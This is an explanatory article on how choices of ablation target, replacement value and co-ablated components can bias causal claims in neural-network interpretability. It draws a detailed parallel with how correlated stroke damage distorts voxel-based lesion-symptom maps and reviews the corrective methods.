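# How the choice of what to ablate, and how, can bias causal claims about neural networks

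## What does an ablation experiment measure, and which choices could bias it?

Ablation means disabling one part of a system to learn what that part does. Physiologists do this by removing or destroying tissue. Researchers who study artificial neural networks overwrite some of the numbers inside a network while it runs and measure how the output changes. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. If a network completes a sentence correctly when intact but fails when a certain part is disabled, the researcher concludes that the part contributed to the correct answer. Researchers can repeat the test on every part to map which ones matter.

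The map of what each part of a network does depends on choices researchers make before measuring anything, namely which part to disturb, what to replace it with, and which other parts to disturb in the same run. A choice that consistently favours some parts over others would lead researchers to credit the wrong parts. Maps of brain function drawn from stroke patients were biased in a similar way, because strokes tend to damage certain regions together.

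A component is any part of a network that a researcher can disturb separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a component as an entity that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, which is the set of numbers it produces on a given input.

### The parts of a transformer

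Almost all of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most later studies use, in which each layer adds to the vector at a token's position instead of replacing it. At any depth, the result is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream.

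Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, consists of many neurons and works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still the field's standard test model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Newer models share this design. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes it in a Llama-type model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

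A final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities for the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution by deleting one term. Components in different layers communicate only through the stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, so deleting that term also changes the input to every later component that reads from the stream. The change in the output therefore combines the direct loss of the head's term with the effects of any changes in the later components' behavior.

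### One ablation and one patch

Consider the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their study of GPT-2 small on sentences of this form, and measured performance by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3 makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John (e³ ≈ 20).

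Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names to the alternatives. The subtraction cancels the effect of a component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it registers only that some name should come next. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so it picks up partial effects that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. But when a run strongly favours the wrong name, damage that pushes all logits towards equality also raises the difference, so it can look like a repair. Looking at the two logits separately guards against that.

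Now suppose that one head in a late layer attends from the final word "to" back to "Mary" and copies the name into the stream at the final position. The numbers that follow are illustrative. To ablate the head:

1. Run the intact model on the sentence. Mary gets a logit of 15 and John 12, a difference of 3.
2. Run the same sentence again, but replace the head's output at the final position with zeros, and let everything after it compute as usual. Mary now gets 13 and John 12, a difference of 1.
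3. Subtract. The head's effect is 3 − 1 = 2.

Activation patching replaces the head's activation with the activation that the same head has on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores the head's activation. The logit difference is 3.
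2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but with the stored clean activation in place of the head's own. Suppose the difference comes out at 1.

The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

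(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 3) / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean result in full.

The two experiments measure slightly different things. Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head was supplying, including information about grammar or that a name should come next. The two sentences in the patch have the same grammar and the same names in the same opening positions, and differ only in who does the giving. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patch can locate only the components that deal with the difference between its two prompts. A head that the patch does not identify may still be essential to something the prompts have in common.

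A compact notation covers single and joint ablations. Let M be a set of components, and let f(M) be the logit difference, averaged over the test sentences, when all the components in M are ablated and the rest are intact. With ∅ for the empty set, f(∅) is the score of the undisturbed model, and the effect of a single component c is

effect of c = f(∅) − f({c})

The effect is positive if c was pushing the model toward Mary and negative if c was pushing it toward John. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines the same function of an ablated set and records the set as a mask, a list with a 0 for each ablated component and a 1 for each intact one. It subtracts in the opposite order, so ablating a helpful component on its own gives a negative score.

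The subtraction relies on a counterfactual idea of cause, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace to the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Their general formula for a component's effect takes the value of the measure when the component has its natural value and subtracts the value of the measure when the researcher forces the component to some alternative. The formula doesn't specify the alternative, so the researcher has to choose what counts as "without it".

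### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without the component's normal activation. To test this, researchers start from a working run and disable parts of it, by ablation or by patching in corrupted activations (noising). A component is sufficient if supplying its normal activation alone brings the behaviour about. To test this, researchers start from a corrupted run and restore parts of it with clean activations (denoising). The patch in the example above was a denoising patch.

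It would be convenient if the two directions always gave the same answer, but they need not. Suppose that only two components, a and b, matter for the choice between Mary and John, and that the intact model scores 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which such components can combine. Their contributions may simply add up; the behaviour may require both (an AND gate); or either may be enough (an OR gate). With illustrative numbers, f(M) looks like this:

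| Ablated set M | Contributions add | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| b only | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When contributions add, ablating one component at a time gives an effect of 2 for component a and 1 for component b, which sum to the whole score of 3. At the AND gate, each component has an effect of 3, so the separate effects sum to 6, twice the whole score. At the OR gate, both effects are zero, and a researcher who ran only these ablations would conclude that neither component contributes to the behaviour. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is 0 in the additive case, −3 at the AND gate and +3 at the OR gate.

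Denoising has the opposite limitation. Restoring a alone in a corrupted run rescues the behaviour at an OR gate but does nothing at an AND gate, because b is still corrupted. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, noising completely recovers AND gates but not OR gates, denoising completely recovers OR gates but not AND gates, and both methods recover components whose contributions add.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) quantify necessity and sufficiency in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They study whether a model picks "is" or "are", but their formulas also apply to the Mary and John example. They define necessity as the fraction of the intact model's score lost when they replace a component's activation with its average. For sufficiency, they instead use the component's activation from the partner sentence and measure how far the score moves towards that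 sentence's score.

Heimersheim and Nanda would call that second operation noising, and so a test of necessity. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since either sentence of the pair can serve as the clean one. The resulting score is what matters. If overwriting a head in the Mary run takes the difference from 3 to 0, the preference for Mary is gone, while a drop to −3 means that head alone was enough to produce the other answer.

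Even then, a component is "enough" only in a restricted sense, because a late component restored from a clean run carries the results of all the clean processing before it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring it can therefore rescue a behaviour even though earlier components did essential work. Necessity is also conditional. In the OR gate, whether a is necessary depends on whether b is intact.

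### Confounds and the three choices

A confound is a factor that varies with a supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that cause. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, simply comparing the two groups will make some of the harm of smoking look like harm from coffee. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who gets the coffee, but the manipulation can still change more than it was meant to. In a remark about networks headed "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero leaves it in the computation but systematically shifts activations outside their normal range.

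A structured confound is a systematic link between the perturbation of one part and some other change, which repetition does not average away. Write the measured effect of component c as

measured effect = t + b + e

where t is the contribution that the researcher wants to know, b is the systematic error that comes with perturbing c, and e is random error. In a network e comes mainly from the choice of test sentences, because the same ablation on the same sentence gives practically the same output every time. Averaging over n independently drawn sentences shrinks the typical size of e in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 cuts it to a tenth. The term b stays where it was. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in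 a predictable manner". More data then makes matters worse in one respect, since the error bars tighten around t + b and the wrong value looks more certain.

The systematic error b can misdirect credit when it is larger for some components than for others. If b were the same for all components, every estimate would shift by the same constant and the ranking would not change. Even when b varies, f(M) itself is not wrong. The difference f(∅) − f({c}) correctly measures the effect of that intervention on that model for those sentences. The error comes from interpreting this difference as the component's contribution to normal operation.

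Three choices could each make b differ between components. Zhang and Nanda list similar choices for patching: how to corrupt the prompt, how many adjacent layers to patch together, and how to measure the outcome. With the logit difference fixed as the measure, the remaining choices concern the intervention.

The ablation target is the component, layer, token position and exact point in the computation where the perturbation is applied. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses the word "confound" for one mistake in choosing the target. If a researcher zeroes a head-sized slice of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, they attribute the effect of a mixture of heads to a single head.

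Ablation types differ in what replaces the original activation. The replacement may be zero, an average, an activation drawn from another input, the activation from a matched counterfactual sentence, a noised value, or a value found by optimisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated doses of a single intervention. On this view, one component can rank above another only because it received a larger dose.

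The co-ablated set S contains the other components ablated in the same run. The effect of c is then f(S) − f(S ∪ {c}), and one-at-a-time ablation is the special case in which S is empty. A component's effect can depend on S. At the OR gate in the table, ablating a has an effect of 0 when b is intact and 3 when b is already ablated. Even when S is empty, later components can change their contributions and partly compensate for the ablation, which is called self-repair.

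## How does correlated stroke damage distort maps of brain function?

Neurologists can seldom switch off part of a human brain to learn what it does, so they study people who already have brain damage from disease or injury, especially stroke patients. In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the tissue there dies. If patients with such damage (a lesion) in one area can no longer name pictures, while patients with lesions elsewhere still can, researchers infer that naming depends on that area. Each patient amounts to one ablation run with its own mask, but the researcher cannot choose which areas the mask covers.

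### Testing the brain one voxel at a time

Researchers used to group patients by lesion site or by deficit and then look for what each group had in common. Bates, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping*, replaced the grouping with a separate statistical test at every point in the brain. A voxel is a small cube of tissue, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. They studied 101 people with language impairments after a stroke in the left hemisphere, and scored how fluently each person spoke and how well they understood speech. The method runs as follows:

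1. Transfer each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain, so that a given voxel marks the same place in everyone.
2. Pick a voxel and divide the patients into those with damage there and those without.
3. Compare the two groups' scores with a t-test, which sets the difference between the averages against the scatter of the scores.
4. Repeat this at every voxel and colour the voxel by its t value.
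5. Keep the voxels that pass a significance threshold strict enough to allow for thousands of tests.

This analysis is mass-univariate, meaning that it tests each voxel as if damage to the others were unrelated. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was still the most popular technique in the field.

In the first maps, fluency suffered most from damage to the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and to white matter in the parietal lobe. Comprehension suffered most from damage to the middle temporal gyrus. These results were surprising because textbooks tie fluent speech to Broca's area in the frontal lobe and comprehension to Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe, just above the middle temporal gyrus.

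Bates and colleagues knew that an area could appear important because of "highly correlated lesions some distance away", so they statistically removed the effect of one voxel at the centre of Broca's area from the tests everywhere else. The insula still mattered for fluency. When they instead removed the effect of a voxel in the insula, Broca's area no longer mattered much. Similarly, the effect of the middle temporal gyrus remained after they controlled for Wernicke's area, but the effect of Wernicke's area disappeared when they did the reverse. This check handles only one voxel at a time, and the researcher must already suspect that voxel.

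### How arteries tie damage together

Most strokes that impair language or thought block the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the outer surface of each hemisphere and some of the tissue deep inside. The artery divides repeatedly on its way to the cortex. Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020) explain in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* that voxels supplied by the same branch tend to be damaged together, and that distant areas can be too if their branches leave the same larger vessel. For example, a blockage in the artery's upper division damages prefrontal and motor areas but spares the temporal lobe.

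They looked for this structure in the lesions of 70 patients with long-standing language impairments, using principal component analysis to find sets of voxels whose damage varies together from patient to patient. They could interpret 17 of the 20 resulting patterns, and most of these resembled the territories of known arterial branches. They judged the match by eye, against hand-drawn maps from older studies of the arteries. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* reports a similar resemblance in ten recurring lesion patterns that together cover the whole brain.

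Lesion research took mass-univariate statistics from functional imaging, which tracks blood flow in healthy people while they perform a task. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, argue that the transfer was unsafe. The vessels behind the imaging signal are much smaller than a voxel, so their layout is unlikely to explain why two voxels are active together. A lesion, however, nearly always spans many voxels, and which ones it spans depends on the disease. Diseases other than stroke have their own patterns. Brain tumours, for instance, are more common in the frontal and temporal regions, as Moore and colleagues note in their 2023 guide.

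### An example with 100 patients

Correlated damage can blur a map of brain function, and it can also make an irrelevant area look more important than the area that matters. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) shows with a diagram how this happens. In a small invented data set that illustrates the arithmetic, damage to either of two places, A1 or A2, causes a deficit. Damage to a third place, B, has no effect, but B lies close to an artery that feeds both A1 and A2.

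| Number of patients | A1 | A2 | B | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | damaged | intact | damaged | yes |
| 20 | intact | damaged | damaged | yes |
| 5 | intact | intact | damaged | no |
| 55 | intact | intact | intact | no |

If we test each place separately, all 20 patients with damage to A1 have the deficit (100%), as do 20 of the 80 without damage there (25%), a difference of 75 percentage points. A2 gives the same result. Of the 45 patients with damage to B, 40 have the deficit (89%), and none of the 55 without damage there do, a difference of 89 points. The deficit is therefore more strongly associated with B, which is irrelevant to it, than with A1 or A2.

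A1 scores below 100 points because its comparison group includes patients with damage to A2, who have the deficit even though A1 is intact. B scores higher than A1 only because damage to B accompanies both damage to A1 and damage to A2. If the same 45 cases of damage to B were spread evenly across the sample, with 18 among the 40 patients with the deficit and 27 among the other 60, the deficit rate would be 40% with or without damage to B, and B would score zero.

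The check that Bates and colleagues used would not catch the error here. In a model that includes A1 and B but leaves out A2, B still accounts for 80 points and A1 for only 20. A researcher would conclude that B matters independently of A1. A comparison of two areas can therefore mislead when a third one matters, though this doesn't prove that Bates and colleagues' result for the insula is wrong.

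A multivariate analysis takes all three places at once. Code damage as 1 and intact tissue as 0 (the reverse of the masks used for networks), and fit

deficit = k + β₁·A1 + β₂·A2 + β₃·B

The 55 patients without damage have no deficit, so k = 0. The five with damage to B alone have none either, so β₃ = 0. The remaining 40 all have the deficit, so β₁ = β₂ = 1. The regression therefore recovers the true coefficients.

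That answer depends on five people. If one of them had the deficit for an unrelated reason, the estimates would move to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If all five were missing from the sample, B would equal A1 + A2 in every remaining patient. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) would then predict all 95 outcomes perfectly, but so would (0, 0, 1), which attributes the deficit entirely to B, and (½, ½, ½). Statisticians call this exact collinearity. Regression cannot determine which of these solutions is correct from the data, and adding more patients of the same three kinds would not help.

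Software may still give an answer, because many programs add a rule for breaking ties. A common rule chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, here ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔, so B again receives the most credit. Xu and colleagues state that voxels that are always damaged together cannot be told apart. Distinguishing them requires a patient with damage to some of those voxels but not others.

### How large the distortion is in real lesions

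To measure the error, a researcher must already know where a function resides, which is what lesion mapping is used to find out. Mah and colleagues avoided this circularity by pairing real lesions with simulated deficits.

The lesions came from 581 patients whose scans at University College London Hospitals showed a recent ischaemic stroke. The researchers aligned the scans, marked damage in voxels 2 mm across and mirrored all lesions onto one hemisphere. They then assumed that an imaginary function depended only on one voxel, so every patient with damage there had the deficit and no one else did. They compared the two groups with the usual voxel-by-voxel test and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the significant cluster. They repeated this for each of the 90,469 voxels that were damaged in at least four patients.

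The average displacement was 15.7 mm (standard deviation 9.15 mm), enough to move a function on the map from one lobe to another, or from the cortex into the white matter beneath it. The errors followed the arteries. Places in the cortex shifted towards deep white matter, and places in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the course of the middle cerebral artery. If the accompanying damage had been random, the errors would have pointed in all directions and cancelled out on average.

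This figure may depend on measuring from the cluster's centre. When a function depends on one voxel, the significant cluster always includes that voxel, and no other voxel can be more strongly associated with the deficit. Mah and colleagues reply that a significance test gives no grounds for preferring one significant voxel to another, and that lesion studies commonly report the centre. Their second set of simulations gives stronger evidence that the displacement doesn't depend on this choice. It used Brodmann areas (BA), the numbered regions of a classic map of the cortex. A patient counted as damaged if the lesion covered at least 20% of an area and the white matter under it, and a damaged patient had a 90% chance of showing the deficit. The mean displacement was 15.9 mm. It was still 15.2 mm when measured from the single most significant voxel, and it averaged 13.6 mm when the researchers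 varied the 20% threshold between 5% and 60%. When damage to different parts of an area can cause the same deficit, each part is in the position of A1 or A2, and even the most significant voxel can lie outside the area.

Voxel-by-voxel maps also mislocated functions that depend on two distant areas. Patients with spatial neglect fail to notice things on one side. Some evidence linked neglect to BA 39 in the parietal lobe and BA 44 in the frontal lobe, while other lesion studies had placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either BA 39 or BA 44. The map centred the deficit in the superior temporal gyrus, which had no role in the simulation. The earlier temporal finding could therefore be an artefact, although the simulation cannot show that it is. In a second simulation, meant to resemble picture naming, damage to either BA 37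 or BA 38 caused the deficit. The map again mislocated it, shifting it heavily towards BA 38, the smaller area, probably because damage near the middle cerebral artery varies less from patient to patient.

They then gave the same two problems to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that assigns every voxel a weight and predicts a deficit when the weights of the damaged voxels add up to more than a threshold. In each of 17 random splits, they trained it on 556 patients and tested it on the other 25. For BA 39 and 44, it detected the deficit in 80% of the patients who had it and correctly predicted no deficit in 97% of those who didn't. For BA 37 and 38, the figures were 86% and 95%. The most heavily weighted voxels identified both true areas in the first problem. In the second problem, the displacement was much smaller than before but still present.

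Two problems are weak support for a general remedy, and Mah and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also take accurate prediction as a sign that the weights are in the right place, but in the 95-patient version of the example, B alone predicts every outcome and causes none of them.

### Why replication reinforces the error

Correlated damage is a structured confound, so the bias remains when other groups repeat a study with new patients, whose arteries have the same layout. Scientists may then trust the biased finding more, as they normally do when a result is replicated. In the 100-patient example, a study of 10,000 people in the same proportions would again find 75 points for A1 and 89 for B, with far smaller margins of error.

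Zhao and colleagues repeated the simulations with their own 70 patients and found a mean displacement of 16.3 mm for single voxels and 22.5 mm for Brodmann areas. The problem has persisted with better data. In simulations on 959 stroke patients, *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026) found that on average 96.2% of the voxels that univariate tests marked as significant lay outside the true target. This share rose with sample size.

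The size of the error in real maps is less certain. Mah and colleagues argue that real deficits can only add to the error they measured, because real brains are messier than their models. But displacements in different directions can partly cancel, so the simulations don't establish a minimum error for every real study. In a doctoral thesis on lesion mapping, Sperber concluded that earlier work had overestimated the bias and that correction factors reduce it.

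### The dispute over what multivariate methods are for

*The next step in modern brain lesion analysis* (Karnath and Smith, 2014), a commentary published alongside the simulations, welcomed multivariate methods, but for a different reason. Karnath and Smith credited voxel-based mapping with ruling out regions that are simply damaged often by strokes, because it compares patients with a deficit to patients without one. They thought it was weak for functions that depend on a network of regions. Two patients may have the same symptom after damage to different parts of the network, and each then counts as evidence against the part the other lost. They preferred to train a classifier on damage to several large regions at once, as Smith and colleagues had done for neglect in 140 patients.

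Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, replied for the original team that this criticism misidentified the problem. He wrote that the main reason to use multivariate methods is the structure of the lesions, and that the error arises even when a function depends on a single place. Large regions hide the error within their borders, because an analysis that groups critical and irrelevant tissue together cannot separate them. He added that entering total lesion volume into the model would make the bias worse, a claim that later studies tested. Finer behavioural scores would not remove the bias either, because it comes from the anatomy of the damage.

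The worked example supports Nachev on the central point. Comparing patients with and without a deficit removes a region whose damage is frequent but unrelated to the deficit, as in the version where damage to B is spread evenly across the sample, but it doesn't remove a region that tends to be damaged together with the region causing the deficit. Karnath and Smith were still right that distributed functions matter, since B scores higher than A1 only because the critical tissue is in two parts. If all 40 patients with the deficit had damage to one critical region A, A would score 100 points and B 89. B would still look significant, but it would no longer rank first.

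Xu and colleagues later used two thought experiments to separate the problem of correlated damage from that of distributed function. In the first, a disease destroys single voxels at random. Mass-univariate maps of a distributed function would then need many patients, but they would be broadly right. In the second, a function depends on one voxel and is mapped with real strokes. The map would be wrong however many patients it included.

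### Missed areas when different lesions cause the same deficit

A map can also leave out areas that matter. In *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (2018), Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues looked for the areas people need to retrieve words. They tested 359 right-handed patients with left-hemisphere strokes on spoken and written picture naming, and adjusted statistically for problems with recognising objects, understanding words and articulating speech. The first analysis found one region in the temporal lobe and one in the frontal lobe.

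Damage to those regions poorly predicted who had the deficit. Among the 162 patients who had lost at least three quarters of one or both regions, only 76 (47%) were impaired on both naming tasks. The rate was 26% after frontal damage that largely spared the temporal region, 43% after temporal damage that largely spared the frontal region, and 68% after damage to both.

The researchers then excluded everyone with more than 25% damage to either region and repeated the analysis on the remaining 127 patients. This revealed a new area in the front part of the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. In the full sample, its association had been too weak to remain significant after correction for multiple tests (a Z score of 2.26), but the score rose to 3.91 with barely a third of the patients left. Many of the excluded patients had an intact putamen but failed at naming because of damage elsewhere,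 which had masked the putamen's contribution.

The result for the new area depends on few patients. Of the 13 remaining patients with substantial damage to the putamen region, three met the criteria for the deficit, compared with six of the 114 without such damage. The analysis used graded naming scores, which carry more information than these counts.

Maps also miss pairs of areas that can stand in for each other, like the inputs to an OR gate. As Moore and colleagues explain in the 2023 guide, anyone with damage to just one of the areas keeps the function, and so counts as evidence that the damaged area is unnecessary.

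Excluding patients step by step can uncover a hidden area only if the earlier steps identified the correct areas. In the 100-patient example, a researcher who trusted the top result, B, would exclude all 45 patients with damage there. The remaining 55 would have no damage and no deficits, so the researcher could not discover A1 or A2 from them.

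## Which corrections did neuroscience adopt, and do they work?

Researchers who map brain function from strokes have tried two main corrections for correlated damage. They adjust the usual voxel-by-voxel test for the size of each patient's lesion, or they replace it with a multivariate analysis. They check both with ground-truth simulations, which pair real lesions with invented deficits, as Mah and colleagues did. Multivariate methods do almost perfectly in some of these simulations and little better than the voxel-by-voxel test in others, so the results depend heavily on the simulation's design.

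### Adjusting for lesion size

Large strokes usually cause worse deficits than small ones, so a voxel that only large lesions reach can look important regardless of its function. The common remedy is to enter total lesion volume into the model as a covariate, so that the test compares patients with and without damage at a voxel as though their lesions were the same size. But a larger lesion is also more likely to include the critical tissue, so removing the effect of volume can remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

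Both things happen in the 100-patient example from the previous section, where damage to A1 or A2 causes the deficit and damage to B only accompanies it. Let volume be the number of damaged places, and for each place separately fit

deficit = k + β·damage + γ·volume

Without a term for lesion volume, β is 0.75 for A1 and 0.89 for B. With it, β drops to 0.06 for A1 and to −1 for B, as if damage to B protected people from the deficit. The correction removes the false finding at B, along with nearly all the evidence for A1 and A2. Patients with damage to A1 have the same lesion volume and the same deficit as patients with damage to A2, so once volume is in the model, damage to A1 explains little more of the deficit.

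Direct total lesion volume control, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2014, rescales the lesions instead. It divides each damaged voxel's value of 1 by the square root of the patient's lesion volume and leaves intact voxels at 0. A damaged voxel then counts as 0.1 in a lesion of 100 voxels and 0.01 in one of 10,000. The squares of a patient's values add up to 1, so large lesions no longer dominate. In the 100-patient example, this milder correction lowers the correlation between damage to B and the deficit from 0.90 to 0.82 and leaves the correlation for A1 at 0.61, so B still ranks first.

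In the 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues, direct control, the milder correction, worked better than using volume as a covariate, but most of the voxels that univariate tests marked as significant still lay outside the true target. The share outside the target was 96.8% without any correction for volume, 95.9% with volume as a covariate, and 94.4% with direct control. Direct control also found 49% of the target's voxels, compared with 42% without correction. Part of its advantage over no correction may arise because the uncorrected analyses included chi-squared tests, which were generally less accurate and cannot take a volume correction.

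### Estimating all places together

A multivariate analysis of voxels has to estimate far more weights than there are patients, so countless sets of weights fit the data equally well. Every method needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule amounts to an assumption about how the brain organises the function being studied.

Support vector regression extends the support vector machine that Mah and colleagues used to graded scores. Zhang and colleagues brought it to lesion mapping in 2014, and DeMarco and Turkeltaub published a toolbox for it in 2018. In its linear form, the method gives each voxel j a weight wⱼ, predicts each patient's score from the weighted damage, and makes this quantity as small as possible:

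½ Σ wⱼ² + C Σ max(0, |errorᵢ| − ε)

Prediction errors smaller than ε add no penalty, and C sets how heavily larger ones are penalized. Because the formula squares the weights, spreading weight over several voxels with correlated damage adds a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. The method therefore suits functions that depend on a wide area, but it blurs the location of those that depend on a small one. To decide which weights to trust, researchers shuffle the scores among the patients many times, refit the model each time, and keep the voxels whose real weights are larger than shuffling usually produces.

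The lasso makes the opposite assumption, that only a few places matter. It minimises

Σ errorᵢ² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on absolute size pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, so the result is a short list of places. The list can still be wrong. In the 100-patient example without the five people who have damage to B alone, the true coefficients (1, 1, 0) fit no better than the false ones (0, 0, 1). The penalty on the true solution is 2λ and the penalty on the false one is λ, so the lasso gives all the credit to B.

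Sparse canonical correlation analysis, which Pustina and colleagues introduced for lesion mapping in 2018, also favours short lists of voxels. It looks for a weighted sum of voxels that correlates as closely as possible with the patients' scores while most of the weights are zero. The software tries several degrees of sparseness and keeps the one that best predicts the scores of patients left out of the fitting. As Moore and colleagues explain, a single test then covers the whole map. If the predictions for the left-out patients beat chance, every voxel left in the model counts as a finding, although none has been tested individually.

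### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis takes a different route. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and researchers have since applied the same rule to artificial networks. Let v(S) be a person's score when the brain areas in the set S are intact and all the others are damaged. Now imagine that a fully damaged brain gets its areas back one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of area i is the average rise in the score at the moment when i returns:

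φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of areas, and the sum runs over every set S of areas that leaves out i. The factor in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the areas in S come back before i does.

Take two areas, a and b, and these illustrative scores on a naming test:

| Intact areas | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a only | 70 |
| b only | 40 |
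| a and b | 100 |

If a returns first, the score rises by 70. If a returns after b, the score rises by 60, from 40 to 100. The Shapley value of a is the average, 65. The rises for b are 40 and 30, so its Shapley value is 35. The two values add up to 100, the full score. Damaging one area at a time in a healthy brain would give effects of 60 for a and 30 for b, leaving 10 points assigned to neither.

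The method also handles areas that can substitute for each other. If either area alone is enough for a score of 100, damaging only one doesn't lower the score, but each has a Shapley value of 50. Each also has a value of 50 when the function needs both areas, so a researcher can't distinguish the two cases using only Shapley values.

The larger difficulty is that researchers never observe most of the scores in the formula. With 41 brain areas there are 2⁴¹ sets, about 2.2 trillion, and a study has a few hundred patients. Researchers therefore train a model on these patients to predict the missing scores, and they sample the orders of return instead of listing them all. If two areas are always damaged together, the predicted score for damage to only one of them is a guess. If the model attributes the deficit to the wrong area, the Shapley values will too.

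### Near-perfect results in simulations

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) ran the most favourable test of multivariate methods in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They took the 581 patients from Mah and colleagues' study, divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas, and made one or two areas responsible for an imaginary function. In the all-or-nothing simulations, an area counted as damaged if the lesion in it exceeded the median size of the lesions that touched the area. In the graded simulations, performance depended on how much of the area was intact.

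They compared two univariate methods with two multivariate ones. One univariate method correlated damage in each area with the score, and the other compared patients with and without damage there. The multivariate methods were the Shapley analysis and a method, here called prediction loss, that removes one area at a time from a prediction model and measures how much worse the predictions get. Accuracy is the share of the 41 areas that a method correctly labels as contributing or not contributing.

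| Simulated deficit | Group comparison | Prediction loss | Shapley analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| One area, graded | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Redundant pair, all-or-nothing | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Redundant pair, graded | 33% | 52% | 64% |
| Synergistic pair, graded | 33% | 53% | 59% |

The group comparison always found the true area in the single-area simulations, but its accuracy was low because it also implicated about 21 of the 40 areas that had no role. Correcting for lesion volume raised its accuracy from 48% to 71% for all-or-nothing deficits and from 46% to 62% for graded ones. The share of credit given to the wrong areas fell from 88% to 26% for all-or-nothing deficits, but only from 87% to 83% for graded ones. The correction helped on average here, although Nachev had predicted that it would make the bias worse, and Zavaglia and colleagues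 cite an earlier simulation study by Inoue and colleagues in which it did.

The multivariate methods' perfect scores probably overstate how accurate they would be with real patients. The true cause was always a whole Brodmann area, and the methods chose among the same Brodmann areas. Real functions are unlikely to follow those borders so exactly, and analysing whole areas hides errors within them, as Nachev had pointed out. The team also trained each multivariate method in two or three ways and reported the most accurate version. A researcher with real patients couldn't pick the best version this way, because the true cause would be unknown.

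The multivariate methods' accuracy fell to between 52% and 64% when a graded deficit depended on two areas working redundantly or synergistically. In the graded simulations, "redundant" meant that performance was the average of how intact the two areas were, so their contributions added up, which is one of the simplest ways two areas can combine. For BA 39 and BA 44, the pair that Mah and colleagues had used to imitate spatial neglect, both methods scored 100% with an all-or-nothing deficit. With a graded deficit, prediction loss scored 26% and the Shapley analysis 33%, compared with 29% for the group comparison.

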